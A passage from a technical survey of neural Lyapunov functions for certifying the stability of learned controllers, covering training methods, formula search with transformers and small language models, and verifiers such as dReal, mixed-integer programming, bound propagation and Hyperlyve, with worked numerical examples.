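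The function max(|x₁|, |x₂|) also falls at every step, and its sublevel sets are squares, so it certifies the whole region. A neural network can compute this function exactly with a few ReLUs, a common type of unit that outputs max(0, z) for an input z, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) and max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). The right shape is obvious in this example, but for most systems training has to find it.

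Prokhorov proposed neural networks as Lyapunov functions in 1994, and Serpen in 2005 and Petridis and Petridis in 2006 took up the idea. In most of these methods, the designer knows the system's equations and trains the network by gradient descent on sampled states. No agent learns from experience, so the methods are not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. Their results still matter for reinforcement learning, because a larger certified region gives an agent more states to explore.

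### Sorting states into safe and unsafe

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, keep the policy fixed and train only the Lyapunov function. Their candidate is

V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x),

the sum of the squared outputs of a network φ. It can never be negative, but it must also be zero only at the origin, so φ may not map any other state to zero. A layer that computed only x₁ − x₂ would break this rule, because it sends the state (1, 1) to zero. Each layer therefore has at least as many outputs as inputs. The top block of its weight matrix has the form GᵀG + εI, which is invertible for every G, and its activation function is zero only at zero. V is then positive away from the origin whatever the weights are, and only the decrease condition remains to be proved.

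Richards and colleagues treat the search for the right shape as a classification problem. A state has the label y = 1 if it lies in the true region of attraction and y = −1 if it does not. The network should give safe states a value below 1 and unsafe states a value above 1. The loss at a state x with successor x' is

max(0, −y(1 − V(x))) + λ max(0, V(x') − V(x)),

where the second term applies only to safe states. An unsafe state with V = 0.7 adds 0.3 to the loss. A safe state with V = 1.4 adds 0.4, plus λ times any rise in V over the next step. In the experiment λ was 1,000, and the group also divided the second term by V(x) to give more weight to states near the origin, where the decrease condition tends to fail.

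Nobody knows the true labels in advance, so the algorithm estimates them as it goes.

1. Find the largest sublevel set that passes the grid check of Berkenkamp and colleagues.
2. Sample states from a somewhat larger sublevel set and simulate each for a fixed number of steps.
3. Label a state safe if its trajectory ends in the certified set, and unsafe otherwise.
4. Train the network on these labels, then return to step 1.

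A safe label is reliable because every trajectory that enters the certified set converges, but a state labeled unsafe may only have needed more time to enter it. A wrong unsafe label can slow the growth of the certified region but cannot make the certificate false, because only the grid check certifies states. Richards and colleagues do not prove that the region grows in every round or ever fills the true region of attraction.

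They tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover from large angles. The policy was a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which minimises a quadratic cost for a linear approximation of the system. The LQR's quadratic Lyapunov function was one baseline. The other used the sum-of-squares method, which searches for a polynomial V such that V and its rate of decrease are both sums of squared polynomials, so neither can be negative. After 18 rounds, the network's sublevel set covered most of the true region and was larger than either baseline's.

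The comparison favours the network, because both baseline functions came from a model without the motor's torque limit. Sum-of-squares methods require polynomial dynamics, and a hard torque limit is not polynomial. Training the network only requires simulating the closed-loop system. But step 2 starts simulations outside the certified set, where a real pendulum might fall. For an unknown system, Richards and colleagues suggest simulating with the mean prediction of a Gaussian-process model.

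### Training the controller as well

In Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, a paper first presented in 2019, the controller and the Lyapunov function change together. The method works in continuous time, where dx/dt = F(x). Its loss, which the paper calls the Lyapunov risk, has one term for each of Lyapunov's conditions:

(1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, ∇V(xᵢ)·F(xᵢ))] + V(0)².

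The sum runs over N sampled states. The first term penalises negative values of V, the second penalises states where V increases, and the last penalises a nonzero value at the origin.

As an example, the system dx/dt = x³ + u has the controller u = −kx, where k starts at 1, and V(x) = x² − x + 0.1 stands in for an untrained network. The loss terms at three sampled states are as follows.

| x | V(x) | Rate of change of V | Penalty |
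|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.85 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The average penalty is 0.296, and V(0)² adds 0.01, so the loss is about 0.31. Gradient descent can lower the loss by changing V, k or both. Suppose it reaches V(x) = x² and k = 2. The rate of change of V is then 2x²(x² − 2), which is negative at all three states, and the loss is zero.

This does not prove stability. If the region of interest extends 1.5 on either side of the origin, V rises at every state in it more than 1.41 from the origin, and none of the samples lies there. Chang and colleagues therefore pass each candidate to a falsifier, a solver that searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition. In the example, it might return x = 1.5, where V rises at a rate of 1.125. Adding this counterexample to the samples raises the loss to 0.28, and training resumes. Once k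 exceeds 2.25, V falls at every state in the region except the origin, so the solver finds no more counterexamples and the candidate is a certificate.

The loss alone could not replace the solver, even with samples at every state, because a network that outputs zero everywhere also has zero loss. The solver rejects that network because it checks that V is positive.

Chang and colleagues add the average of ‖xᵢ‖ − αV(xᵢ) to the loss to enlarge the region of attraction. They describe this term as controlling how quickly V grows with distance. In the printed formula, however, ‖xᵢ‖ does not depend on the network, so minimizing the term only increases V.

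Similar loops had existed without neural networks. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, searched for polynomial control Lyapunov functions using a controller that demonstrated what to do at each counterexample. They proved that their search converges. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*, restricted the candidates to a convex set. Each counterexample removes part of the set, and the search finds a valid function in finitely many steps if the valid functions occupy a nonzero volume within it. This guarantee does not hold for neural networks, because gradient descent can get stuck and training on a new counterexample can undo earlier progress.

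Chang and colleagues differentiate the loss through known equations, so their method is optimisation rather than reinforcement learning. *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (2021) later used the same loss in reinforcement learning by estimating it from an agent's trajectories.

### Four test systems

Chang and colleagues tested their method on an inverted pendulum, a vehicle following a circular path, a ducted fan that models a hovering aircraft, and a two-link balancing robot. They started each controller from the LQR solution, because random starting values rarely led to a good controller. They report that training enlarged the regions of attraction by 300 to 600 per cent compared with LQR.

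On the pendulum, the conditions held for all states within a distance of 6 from the origin, except in a small ball around the origin. The LQR region was an ellipse with diameters of 6 and 0.1, and the sum-of-squares region was an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. The comparison with sum-of-squares is hard to interpret because the paper states that the sum-of-squares function passed the solver's complete check, but also that many trajectories escape from its region. If both statements refer to the same controller, the check should have ruled out the escapes.

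Training took much longer for the larger systems. Compared with the pendulum, which has two state variables, it took 57 times as long for the ducted fan, which has six, and 235 times as long for the robot, which has four. For both larger systems, the group also relaxed the conditions slightly after training to avoid numerical problems in the solver.

The proofs leave out a ball around the origin, where V and its rate of change are too close to zero for the solver to check. By the paper's formula, this ball has a radius of 0.2 for the pendulum and 0.1 for the other systems. For the two-link robot, the conditions hold only up to a distance of 0.5 from the origin, so the unchecked ball is a fifth as wide as the region where they hold. Like the grid check, the proofs show that the state comes close to the origin but not that it converges there.

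Errors can also go undetected inside the unchecked ball around the origin. A vehicle on a circular path has to keep its wheels turned, so the steering input at the equilibrium is not zero. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found that the published code forces this input to be zero, so the origin is not an equilibrium and a guarantee of convergence to it is invalid. A solver would normally detect the displaced equilibrium, because V cannot decrease where the state does not move, but it cannot do so if that equilibrium lies inside the ball.

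### Conditions that hold by construction

A designer can choose a network that satisfies some of the Lyapunov conditions whatever its weights, as Richards and colleagues did. This leaves the solver less to check, but it also limits the functions the network can represent.

With squared features, every layer must be at least as wide as the state, but V can still have several local minima. At a second minimum the gradient of V is zero, so in continuous time no controller can make V decrease there, and training has to remove that minimum.

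State-dependent quadratic forms have the same weakness. A network outputs a matrix R(x), and V(x) = xᵀ(εI + R(x)ᵀR(x))x, which is at least ε‖x‖². With one state variable, ε = 0.1 and R(x) = x − 2, V is 1.1 at x = 1 but 0.4 at x = 2, and it rises again for larger x. This form also excludes functions flatter than ε‖x‖² near the origin, such as x⁴.

Input-convex networks avoid extra valleys. The weights between their hidden layers are never negative, and their activation functions are convex and never decrease, so the output h(x) is a convex function of the state. A typical candidate is

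V(x) = max(0, h(x) − h(0)) + ε‖x‖².

V is convex, and its only minimum is at the origin. However, the sublevel sets of a convex function are convex, so the certified region must contain the whole line segment between any two of its states. If the true region is crescent-shaped, V can certify only a convex part of it.

*PolarNet* (2026) presents its network as the first Lyapunov architecture that guarantees a single critical point (a state where the slope of V is zero). A smooth, strictly convex V with its minimum at the origin already has this property, so the advantage over input-convex networks would have to come from allowing non-convex shapes.

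Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use another way to allow such shapes. Their Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet, is

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where G is a network that stretches every distance by a factor between μ and ν. V then lies between μ²‖x‖²/2 and ν²‖x‖²/2. G distorts space without folding or tearing it, so each sublevel set is a distorted ball that may have dents. The restriction is on how elongated it can be. The set V ≤ c contains a ball of radius √(2c)/ν and lies inside one of radius √(2c)/μ, so with μ = 0.5 and ν = 2 it can reach at most four times as far in one direction as in another. It could not match the LQR ellipse in Chang and colleagues' pendulum test, which was 60 times as long as it was wide.

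Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, build in the decrease condition as well, by changing the dynamics. They train a model to predict how a system moves, which is supervised learning without a controller. *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (2020) restates their correction. If f̂(x) is the uncorrected prediction of dx/dt and V is an input-convex candidate, let

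β = ∇V(x)·f̂(x) + αV(x).

If β is positive, V is not falling fast enough, and the model subtracts β∇V(x)/‖∇V(x)‖² from its prediction. For example, if f̂(x) = x, V(x) = x² and α = 1, then β is 3x², the correction is 1.5x, and the corrected model is dx/dt = −0.5x. V now falls at exactly the required rate, x².

The certificate proves that the corrected model, but not the real system, is stable from every starting state. This stability is also its main limitation, because the model cannot represent a system with a second equilibrium or one that diverges from some states. If it learned a system like the clipped one from the first section, it would predict a return to the origin from x = 3, although the real state would diverge.

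### Sampling on both sides of the boundary

Training on counterexamples works best when the controller and V are almost right at the start. Li and colleagues therefore put another stage first, which uses a theorem by the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov. An ordinary Lyapunov function can certify part of the region of attraction without showing where the rest of it ends. Zubov's function W is zero at the origin, stays below 1 throughout the region of attraction and approaches 1 at its boundary. One version satisfies

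∇W(x)·F(x) = −a(1 + W(x))(1 − W(x))‖x‖^p,

and its solution is the hyperbolic tangent of a times the total of ‖x‖^p along the future trajectory. In other words, W is an undiscounted value function squeezed into the range from 0 to 1.

The earlier scalar system with k = 1, dx/dt = x³ − x, shows how this works. Its region of attraction is the interval between −1 and 1. With a = 1 and p = 2, the solution is W(x) = x²/(2 − x²), which is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at x = 0.9 and 0.96 at x = 0.99, and reaches 1 at the boundary.

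During training the network only approximates W, but its values already indicate where the boundary might be. Li and colleagues draw half of their training states from the current estimate of the region and half from states where the output is close to 1. They use both because the region could collapse if all the samples came from outside it, and nothing would drive it to grow if they all came from inside. Uniform sampling fails in higher dimensions because it almost never selects states in the region. For a cart balancing a pole, the final region filled less than 1 per cent of the training domain.

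The algorithm also periodically simulates trajectories from the estimated region and enlarges the training domain to contain those that converge. To avoid simulating each trajectory to the end, it sums the cost over a short time and adds the network's estimate of the remaining cost from the state reached. This is the standard way to learn value functions in reinforcement learning, and Li and colleagues also borrow the field's division into an actor, which controls the system, and a critic, which evaluates the control. But the method requires the system's equations.

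The second stage searches for counterexamples and trains on them. The table compares the resulting volumes with the best of three earlier methods, averaged over repeated runs.

| System | State variables | Best earlier method | Li and colleagues | Evidence for the new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | proof |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 24 | 122 | proof |
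| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | proof |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | search for counterexamples |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | simulated trajectories |

The planar quadrotor's region has about 150,000 times the volume it had before, which is equivalent to being about 7.3 times as wide in each of six dimensions. A search found no counterexamples, but the region is not certified because the solver could prove only that the quadrotor never leaves a smaller sublevel set. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, longer searches often still found counterexamples, although all of the more than one million simulated trajectories converged.

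On the cart and pole, the group also tested the method with parts removed or replaced. Without the first stage, or with random sampling, every run failed even the test with simulated trajectories. With the first stage alone, every run passed that test, but none passed the search for counterexamples or the formal proof. A controller can therefore pass the simulation test even when its Lyapunov function violates the required conditions.

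*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses two stages in a different order, first training with counterexamples over the whole region of interest and then refining the networks to enlarge the region of attraction. Its controllers and Lyapunov functions also depend on system parameters that can vary.

### Whether a flexible shape helps

Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared several forms of V under the same conditions. They first trained a controller to imitate LQR, then trained V for that controller, and finally trained both together until a solver certified a square around the origin. Afterwards, they checked successive rings around the square, without further training, until one failed. The table shows the average certified areas over five runs, before and after this expansion. The two input-convex versions differ in the term that keeps V positive, which is either the squared norm of the state or the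 sum of its absolute values.

| Form of V | Pendulum, before | Pendulum, after | Path tracking, before | Path tracking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Input-convex, absolute values | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Input-convex, squared norm | 34 | 212 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Plain network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |

PLNet did best on the pendulum. The quadratic function beat every network except PLNet on both systems, and after expansion it also beat PLNet on path tracking. Tighter limits on PLNet's shape improved its results. With ν = 1, which allows a region to reach at most twice as far in one direction as in another, the expanded areas in a single run were 1,511 and 27.1, the largest of all the settings tested.

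This result does not necessarily contradict the case for flexible functions, because the task differs from the one Richards and colleagues studied. Their policy was fixed, so V had to match a region whose shape was already determined. Here the controller is also trained and can change the closed-loop system to suit V. In the quadratic case, only the controller was trained. The pendulum's motor could also produce about eight times the maximum gravitational torque, which left the controller plenty of freedom. Both systems have only two state variables, though, and an ellipsoid's disadvantage can grow quickly with dimension. The solver again excluded a small neighbourhood of the origin.

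### Searching for a formula

A trained network is a long expression that people cannot read and that is hard to check with a solver, so some researchers look for a short formula instead. *Combining Neural Networks and Symbolic Regression for Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery* (Feng, Zou and Shi, 2024) combines a neural Lyapunov function with symbolic regression, a search for formulas that fit given values. It finds valid functions for six systems with up to six state variables.

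Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to translate a system's equations directly into a formula for V. This is supervised learning, so it needs many examples of systems with known Lyapunov functions. They generate these backwards, by choosing V first and then constructing a system that it fits. For example, let V = x² + 2y², whose gradient is (2x, 4y). Moving against the gradient lowers V, and moving at right angles to it leaves V unchanged. Adding y times the perpendicular vector (−2y, x) to the negative gradient gives

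dx/dt = −2x − 2y², dy/dt = −4y + xy.

V falls along every trajectory of this system at the rate 4x² + 16y², but its formula is not obvious from the equations. The real procedure adds more random factors so that the transformer cannot simply learn to reverse the construction.

The transformer's first guess was correct for 99 per cent of new polynomial systems generated backwards. It found a correct formula within 50 guesses for 73 per cent of random systems that a sum-of-squares program could solve. Adding 300 examples of a related, easier problem to a million training examples raised this to 83 per cent. In another test, 25 master's students in mathematics each had half an hour to solve three problems from a similar set. They solved 9 per cent of their 75 problems, while the model solved 84 per cent of the full set.

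Alfarano and colleagues ran their hardest test on random systems that nobody had solved, after removing those with an obvious instability. The transformer found Lyapunov functions for 10 to 12 per cent of the polynomial systems and 12.7 per cent of the non-polynomial ones. The group's sum-of-squares program found them for about 1 per cent of the polynomial systems. Many of the remaining systems are probably unstable and have no Lyapunov function, so the share of solvable systems the transformer missed is unknown. The systems were small, with at most five equations. Three existing tools that train neural networks did worse, but they search for functions valid near the equilibrium, while Alfarano and colleagues search for functions valid everywhere.

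*Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a transformer that proposes formulas, rather than to train a controller. A falsifier tests the candidate formulas, and a risk-seeking policy gradient updates the transformer. This update learns from the best candidates instead of the average one, which suits a search that needs only one success. The method does not need solved examples. It found functions valid near the equilibrium for systems with up to ten dimensions, and some of these functions were new to the control literature.

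Language models are poor at choosing the coefficients of a formula, so *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) uses a small language model to propose only the terms, such as x₁² and x₁x₂. For fixed terms, V and its rate of change are both linear in the coefficients, so convex optimisation can fit the coefficients. The language model is trained by supervised learning. When all its proposals for a system fail, a local search adds, removes or swaps terms, and the successful results become new training examples.

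On 109 systems from the control literature, SLyM found an accepted function for 92, compared with 68 for a standard sum-of-squares program, 63 for the best of three tools that train neural networks, and 41 for Alfarano and colleagues' transformer. Much of the gain comes from choosing the terms and fitting the coefficients separately. When Fu and colleagues kept the terms from the older transformer's formulas and refitted the coefficients, the number of systems solved rose from 141 to 263 out of 600 generated ones, so the transformer's terms had often been right even when its coefficients were wrong. SLyM solved 326 of the same systems.

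For one textbook system, SLyM found V = x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, which the quadratic lower bounds of PLNets and input-convex networks would exclude near the origin. For another, it found x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² in place of a published polynomial with eight terms. SLyM's acceptance test combined formal and numerical checks, so the functions it accepted were not always proved to be Lyapunov functions.

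## Checking a neural Lyapunov function over a whole region

A training loss of zero shows only that the Lyapunov conditions hold at the sampled states, and samples can easily miss a violation when there are many state variables. Suppose a system has six state variables, and V rises only inside a small box whose sides are a hundredth as long as the region's. The box fills one part in 10¹² of the region, so a million random samples have about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. Training on counterexamples helps, but a network can overfit to those too. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) suspect that such overfitting is why one of their training methods failed on a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

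A verifier has to determine whether the Lyapunov conditions hold at every state in the region. The available methods differ mainly in how they reduce this check over infinitely many states to a finite computation.

### What has to hold

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, make V positive by construction, with

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁,

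where φ is a network, R is a trainable matrix and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. This leaves the decrease condition to prove. Yang and colleagues require V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for a small positive κ, so V must fall by at least a fixed share at every step.

Even if V falls everywhere in a box, the box need not lie in the region of attraction, because a trajectory can leave it and enter states that nobody has checked. Earlier methods therefore checked the decrease condition throughout a box and then took the largest sublevel set that fits inside. Yang and colleagues choose a level ρ and require every state x in the box to satisfy

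V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x' is in the box.

V may now rise wherever it is at least ρ. The certified region is the part of the box where V is below ρ, and it can run along the sides of the box instead of just touching them. In the group's example, both state variables shrink by a tenth at each step, and V is the squared distance from the origin. The new method certifies the whole square box, whereas the older one certifies only a disc inside it. The condition on x' is necessary because a discrete step can jump over the edge of the box. The group uses bisection to find the largest ρ that passes the check.

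The older condition made certification impossible for a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. A search during training always found some state in the box where V rose.

### One box by hand

Many verifiers bound the change in V over a box of states. The clipped system from the first section shows how. When x is above 0.71, the motor pushes with its full force and the next state is 1.2x − 0.5. Let V(x) = |x|, which a ReLU network can compute exactly. To show that V falls for every x between 0.8 and 1.2, interval arithmetic carries the range of x through the calculation:

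- The next state lies between 0.46 and 0.94, so V(x') is at most 0.94.
- V(x) is at least 0.8.
- The change V(x') − V(x) is therefore at most 0.14.

This bound is positive, so it does not prove that V decreases. V actually falls by at least 0.26 everywhere in the box. The bound is too loose because it subtracts V at x = 0.8 from V after a step from x = 1.2, although both terms should use the same starting x.

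Cutting the box at x = 1 solves the problem. In the left half, V(x') is at most 0.70 and V(x) is at least 0.80, so the change is at most −0.10. In the right half, the change is at most 0.94 − 1.00 = −0.06. Both bounds are negative, so V falls at every state in the original box.

This procedure of bounding, splitting the boxes that fail and trying again is called branch and bound. Unlike a uniform grid, it uses small boxes only where larger ones fail. Near the origin, the policy halves the state, so a box from a to b passes whenever b is less than 2a. Twenty boxes, each almost twice as wide as the one before, cover the range from a millionth to 0.71. But interval arithmetic cannot prove the condition for a box that contains the origin. For a box from 0 to b, V(x') is at most b/2 and V(x) is at least 0, so the bound on the change is b/2, which is positive however small b is.

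### Solvers for real arithmetic

Chang and colleagues used a satisfiability solver as the falsifier in *Neural Lyapunov Control*. It takes a formula stating that a violation exists, for example that V fails to decrease at some state in the region. The solver discards boxes of states where interval bounds rule out a violation and splits the others.

dReal, a solver that several Lyapunov tools use, accepts sines, exponentials and other functions that appear in physical models and networks. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, developed the theory behind it. The user sets a tolerance δ, and the solver gives one of two answers. Either the formula has no solution, which proves the Lyapunov conditions, or a weakened formula has one, in which each inequality may be off by up to δ. A state returned with the weakened formula may be a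 real violation or only a near miss.

For dx/dt = −x, the function V(x) = x² falls at the rate 2x². With δ = 0.001, the solver can return any state within 0.022 of the origin as a counterexample, because V falls there at a rate below 0.001, even though V is a valid Lyapunov function. Making this radius ten times smaller requires a δ a hundred times smaller. With V(x) = |x|, which falls at the rate |x|, the radius is only 0.001, so a function with a corner at the origin is easier to check there than a smooth one.

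*Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) mentions an exact alternative, the solver Z3, but Z3 supports only polynomials. General-purpose solvers are also slow because they make little use of a network's layered structure. Yang and colleagues note that methods based on these solvers have produced only simple controllers.

### Mixed-integer programming

A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, and a mixed-integer program can represent it exactly. Such a program optimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables limited to 0 or 1. Suppose the input y of a ReLU lies between −2 and 3, and its output is w. Dai and colleagues add a variable β that is 0 or 1, with the constraints

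w ≥ 0, w ≥ y, w ≤ 3β, w ≤ y + 2(1 − β).

If β is 1, the constraints force w = y and y ≥ 0. If β is 0, they force w = 0 and y ≤ 0. Together the two cases describe the ReLU exactly.

Dai and colleagues encode V, the controller and the dynamics in this way. A solver finds the largest value of V(x') − (1 − κ)V(x) in a box. Their form of V does not guarantee positivity, so a second run finds the worst violation of it. If both maxima are zero, the conditions hold. Otherwise the solver returns the states with the worst violations. A final program finds the lowest value of V on the boundary of the box, which gives the largest sublevel set inside the box.

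Every neuron can add a variable and so double the number of combinations. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, V has 36 hidden neurons and appears twice, at the current state and at the next. The controller adds 24 neurons and the dynamics 20, for a total of up to 116 variables, or about 8 × 10³⁴ combinations. The solver can exclude most of them without trying them, but training and verification still took 65.7 hours for a fairly small box, using a method that differentiates the solver's worst-case violation and reduces it directly. Adding counterexamples to a training set instead produced no result for the quadrotor after five days, but on a pendulum it took 8 seconds, while the direct method took 224.

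The encoding requires piecewise linear dynamics, so the group trained a network to approximate the quadrotor's equations. The certificate applies to this approximation. When they simulated the original equations, V sometimes rose, although the quadrotor always reached its goal. A more accurate approximation would have needed a network too large for the solver.

*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) reduces computation by using a fast gradient-based search for violations alongside the exact solver during training. Ledesma Martin and Pauli used a mixed-integer solver on the networks compared in the previous section and found that squared terms in V, as in a PLNet, make the program quadratic and generally slower to solve.

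### Bound propagation

Interval arithmetic failed on the box from 0.8 to 1.2 because it bounds V(x') and V(x) separately, even though both depend on the same x. Linear bound propagation keeps this dependence. In that box, V(x') = 1.2x − 0.5 and V(x) = x, so the change is 0.2x − 0.5. The method finds the exact maximum of this change, −0.26, without splitting the box.

The verifier loses precision at a ReLU whose input can have either sign, because it has to enclose the ReLU between straight lines. For an input y between −2 and 3, the upper line is 0.6(y + 2), which gives 1.2 at y = 0, where the true output is 0. Splitting the box narrows the range of inputs and brings the lines closer to the function. Similar lines enclose sines and products, so the verifier can use the system's original equations without needing a network to approximate them.

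The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this method with branch and bound and processes many boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. Yang and colleagues extended it to handle the operations in their control problems. They tested it on networks trained in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, which had verified them with mixed-integer programming. Verification with α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds instead of 448 for a cart balancing a pole, and 217 instead of 1,935 for a six-state model of an aircraft that takes off vertically. It was slightly slower on a pendulum because startup took most of the time.

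For their own networks, Yang and colleagues used only a gradient-based search for counterexamples during training and ran the verifier afterwards. The verifier certified the planar quadrotor in 1.1 hours. The controller was a network, but V was quadratic, a form they describe as often easier to train.

Bound propagation fails by running out of time or memory, because it keeps splitting the boxes that do not pass. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Lyapunov problem on which teams can compare their verifiers. The problem uses the planar quadrotor but replaces its dynamics with a ReLU network, so that there are no sines or cosines.

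### Splitting the network into linear pieces

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, divide the region along the boundaries where V changes slope. A ReLU network cuts its input space into polytopes, shapes with flat sides, and is linear (up to a constant) on each. Their program starts in one polytope, crosses each of its sides into the neighboring polytope, and continues until it has found them all. It works through the network layer by layer, so separate processors can explore the pieces of a layer independently.

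Within a piece, the lowest value of V is at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to prove that V is positive. The gradient of V is constant there, which leaves only the dynamics to bound in the decrease condition. For example, take

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂,

and V = |x₁| + |x₂|, in a square that extends 3 from the origin in each direction. V has four pieces, one per quadrant. Where x₁ is positive and x₂ negative, the gradient is (1, −1), and V changes at the rate −x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂, which is negative. Where both are positive, the gradient is (1, 1) and the rate is −x₁ + x₁x₂ − x₂, which is 3 at the corner (3, 3). By symmetry, both lower quadrants pass and both upper ones fail. The program would return a counterexample from each failing quadrant, and training would continue with both.

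This system has no polynomial Lyapunov function that works from every starting state, but Yarbrough and colleagues found a ReLU network whose output decreases throughout a square extending 10 units in each direction. Training and checking took 8 seconds.

They also compared verifiers on the same trained networks, with a one-hour limit. For a two-joint robot arm with four state variables, Hyperlyve needed 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the two best verifiers in the 2026 competition, ran out of time. Both also ran out of time on models of an epidemic spreading among seven to ten connected populations, which took Hyperlyve about 3 seconds each. On the three-variable Lorenz system, Vibecheck was faster, at 8.4 seconds against Hyperlyve's 11.7. The test favours Hyperlyve somewhat, because its own training loop produced all the networks.

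Yarbrough and colleagues treat the whole box as certified and compare its size favourably with the regions of attraction from other methods, but their checks alone do not justify this. In the example above, x₁ grows at a rate of 90 at the point (10, 10), so a state that starts there leaves the box at once, and the certificate does not cover V outside the box. Only a sublevel set that fits inside the box is certain to lie in the region of attraction. This problem does not arise for the epidemic models, because the infected share of each population always stays between 0 and 1.

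### The ball around the equilibrium

V and its rate of change both approach zero at the equilibrium, so close enough to it, any fixed numerical error exceeds the decrease that the verifier has to prove. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) notes that satisfiability solvers and network verifiers both have this problem. The usual remedy is to leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, its radius is about 0.01 in *LyZNet* (2024) and about 0.0001 in FOSSIL, both of which are based on dReal. Hyperlyve leaves out only 10⁻⁶ in each direction, partly because its V is piecewise linear. Dai and colleagues leave out no neighbourhood but accept violations of about 10⁻⁶, so V may still rise wherever it is below 10⁻⁶/κ.

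Like the grid check, a proof with such a hole does not establish asymptotic stability. At best, it shows that the state comes close to the equilibrium and stays close, which Ledesma Martin and Pauli call practical stability. The same limit applies to Hyperlyve's experiments, although its theorems guarantee asymptotic stability for an idealised version without the hole.

A separate argument can cover the hole, because near the equilibrium a smooth system is almost linear. Write the dynamics as dx/dt = Ax + g(x), where g contains the terms that vanish faster than x. If the linear part is stable, one can choose a positive definite matrix Q and solve PA + AᵀP = −Q for P. The quadratic function xᵀPx then changes at the rate

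−xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x).

The first term is at most −λ‖x‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. It is therefore enough to show that 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r‖x‖² for some r below λ, as *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) explains.

Both sides of this inequality are zero at the origin, so dReal still returns false counterexamples. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* avoids them with the mean value theorem. Since g(x) is an average of the derivative Dg between the origin and x, multiplied by x, one can check that 2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r instead. At the origin, the left side is 0 and r is positive, which leaves room for numerical error.

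For dx/dt = x³ − 2x, the linear part is −2x and the remainder is g(x) = x³. With Q = 4, the Lyapunov equation gives P = 1, so the quadratic function is x². The derivative of g is 3x², and the condition becomes 6x² ≤ r. With r = 3.9, it holds for every state within 0.8 of the origin. The true region of attraction extends to a distance of 1.41, but 0.8 is far more than enough to cover the hole.

The verifier then has to check the neural V only on a shell where its value lies between two levels c₁ and c₂, as in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). If the set where V is at most c₁ lies inside the region that the quadratic function certifies, the two proofs together show that a trajectory crosses the shell and then converges. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) splits the check similarly and uses either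 dReal or α,β-CROWN on the outer part. The task is even simpler if the dynamics and the controller are both piecewise linear. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) keeps the excluded neighborhood of the origin inside the piece that contains the origin, where the closed-loop system is exactly linear and its matrix determines whether it is stable.

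### Putting the verifier's bounds into training

Training on counterexamples stops improving a network once no search can find a violation. The verifier may still need hours, because its upper bounds on the change in V can be positive even where V falls. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains on the bounds. In the box from 0.8 to 1.2, an ordinary loss is zero because no state violates the condition. A certified loss based on interval arithmetic would be 0.14, and training would change the networks until the bound was negative. Gradient descent can lower the bound because it is computed by a chain of simple operations that can be differentiated.

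The method first divides the region of interest into boxes. After each pass through the data, it halves every box that has not yet passed the check, splitting along the direction that lowers the loss most. A second term in the loss penalises actual violations that a gradient-based search finds. A third term rewards a large certified region, because V could otherwise grow large everywhere and shrink that region to almost nothing.

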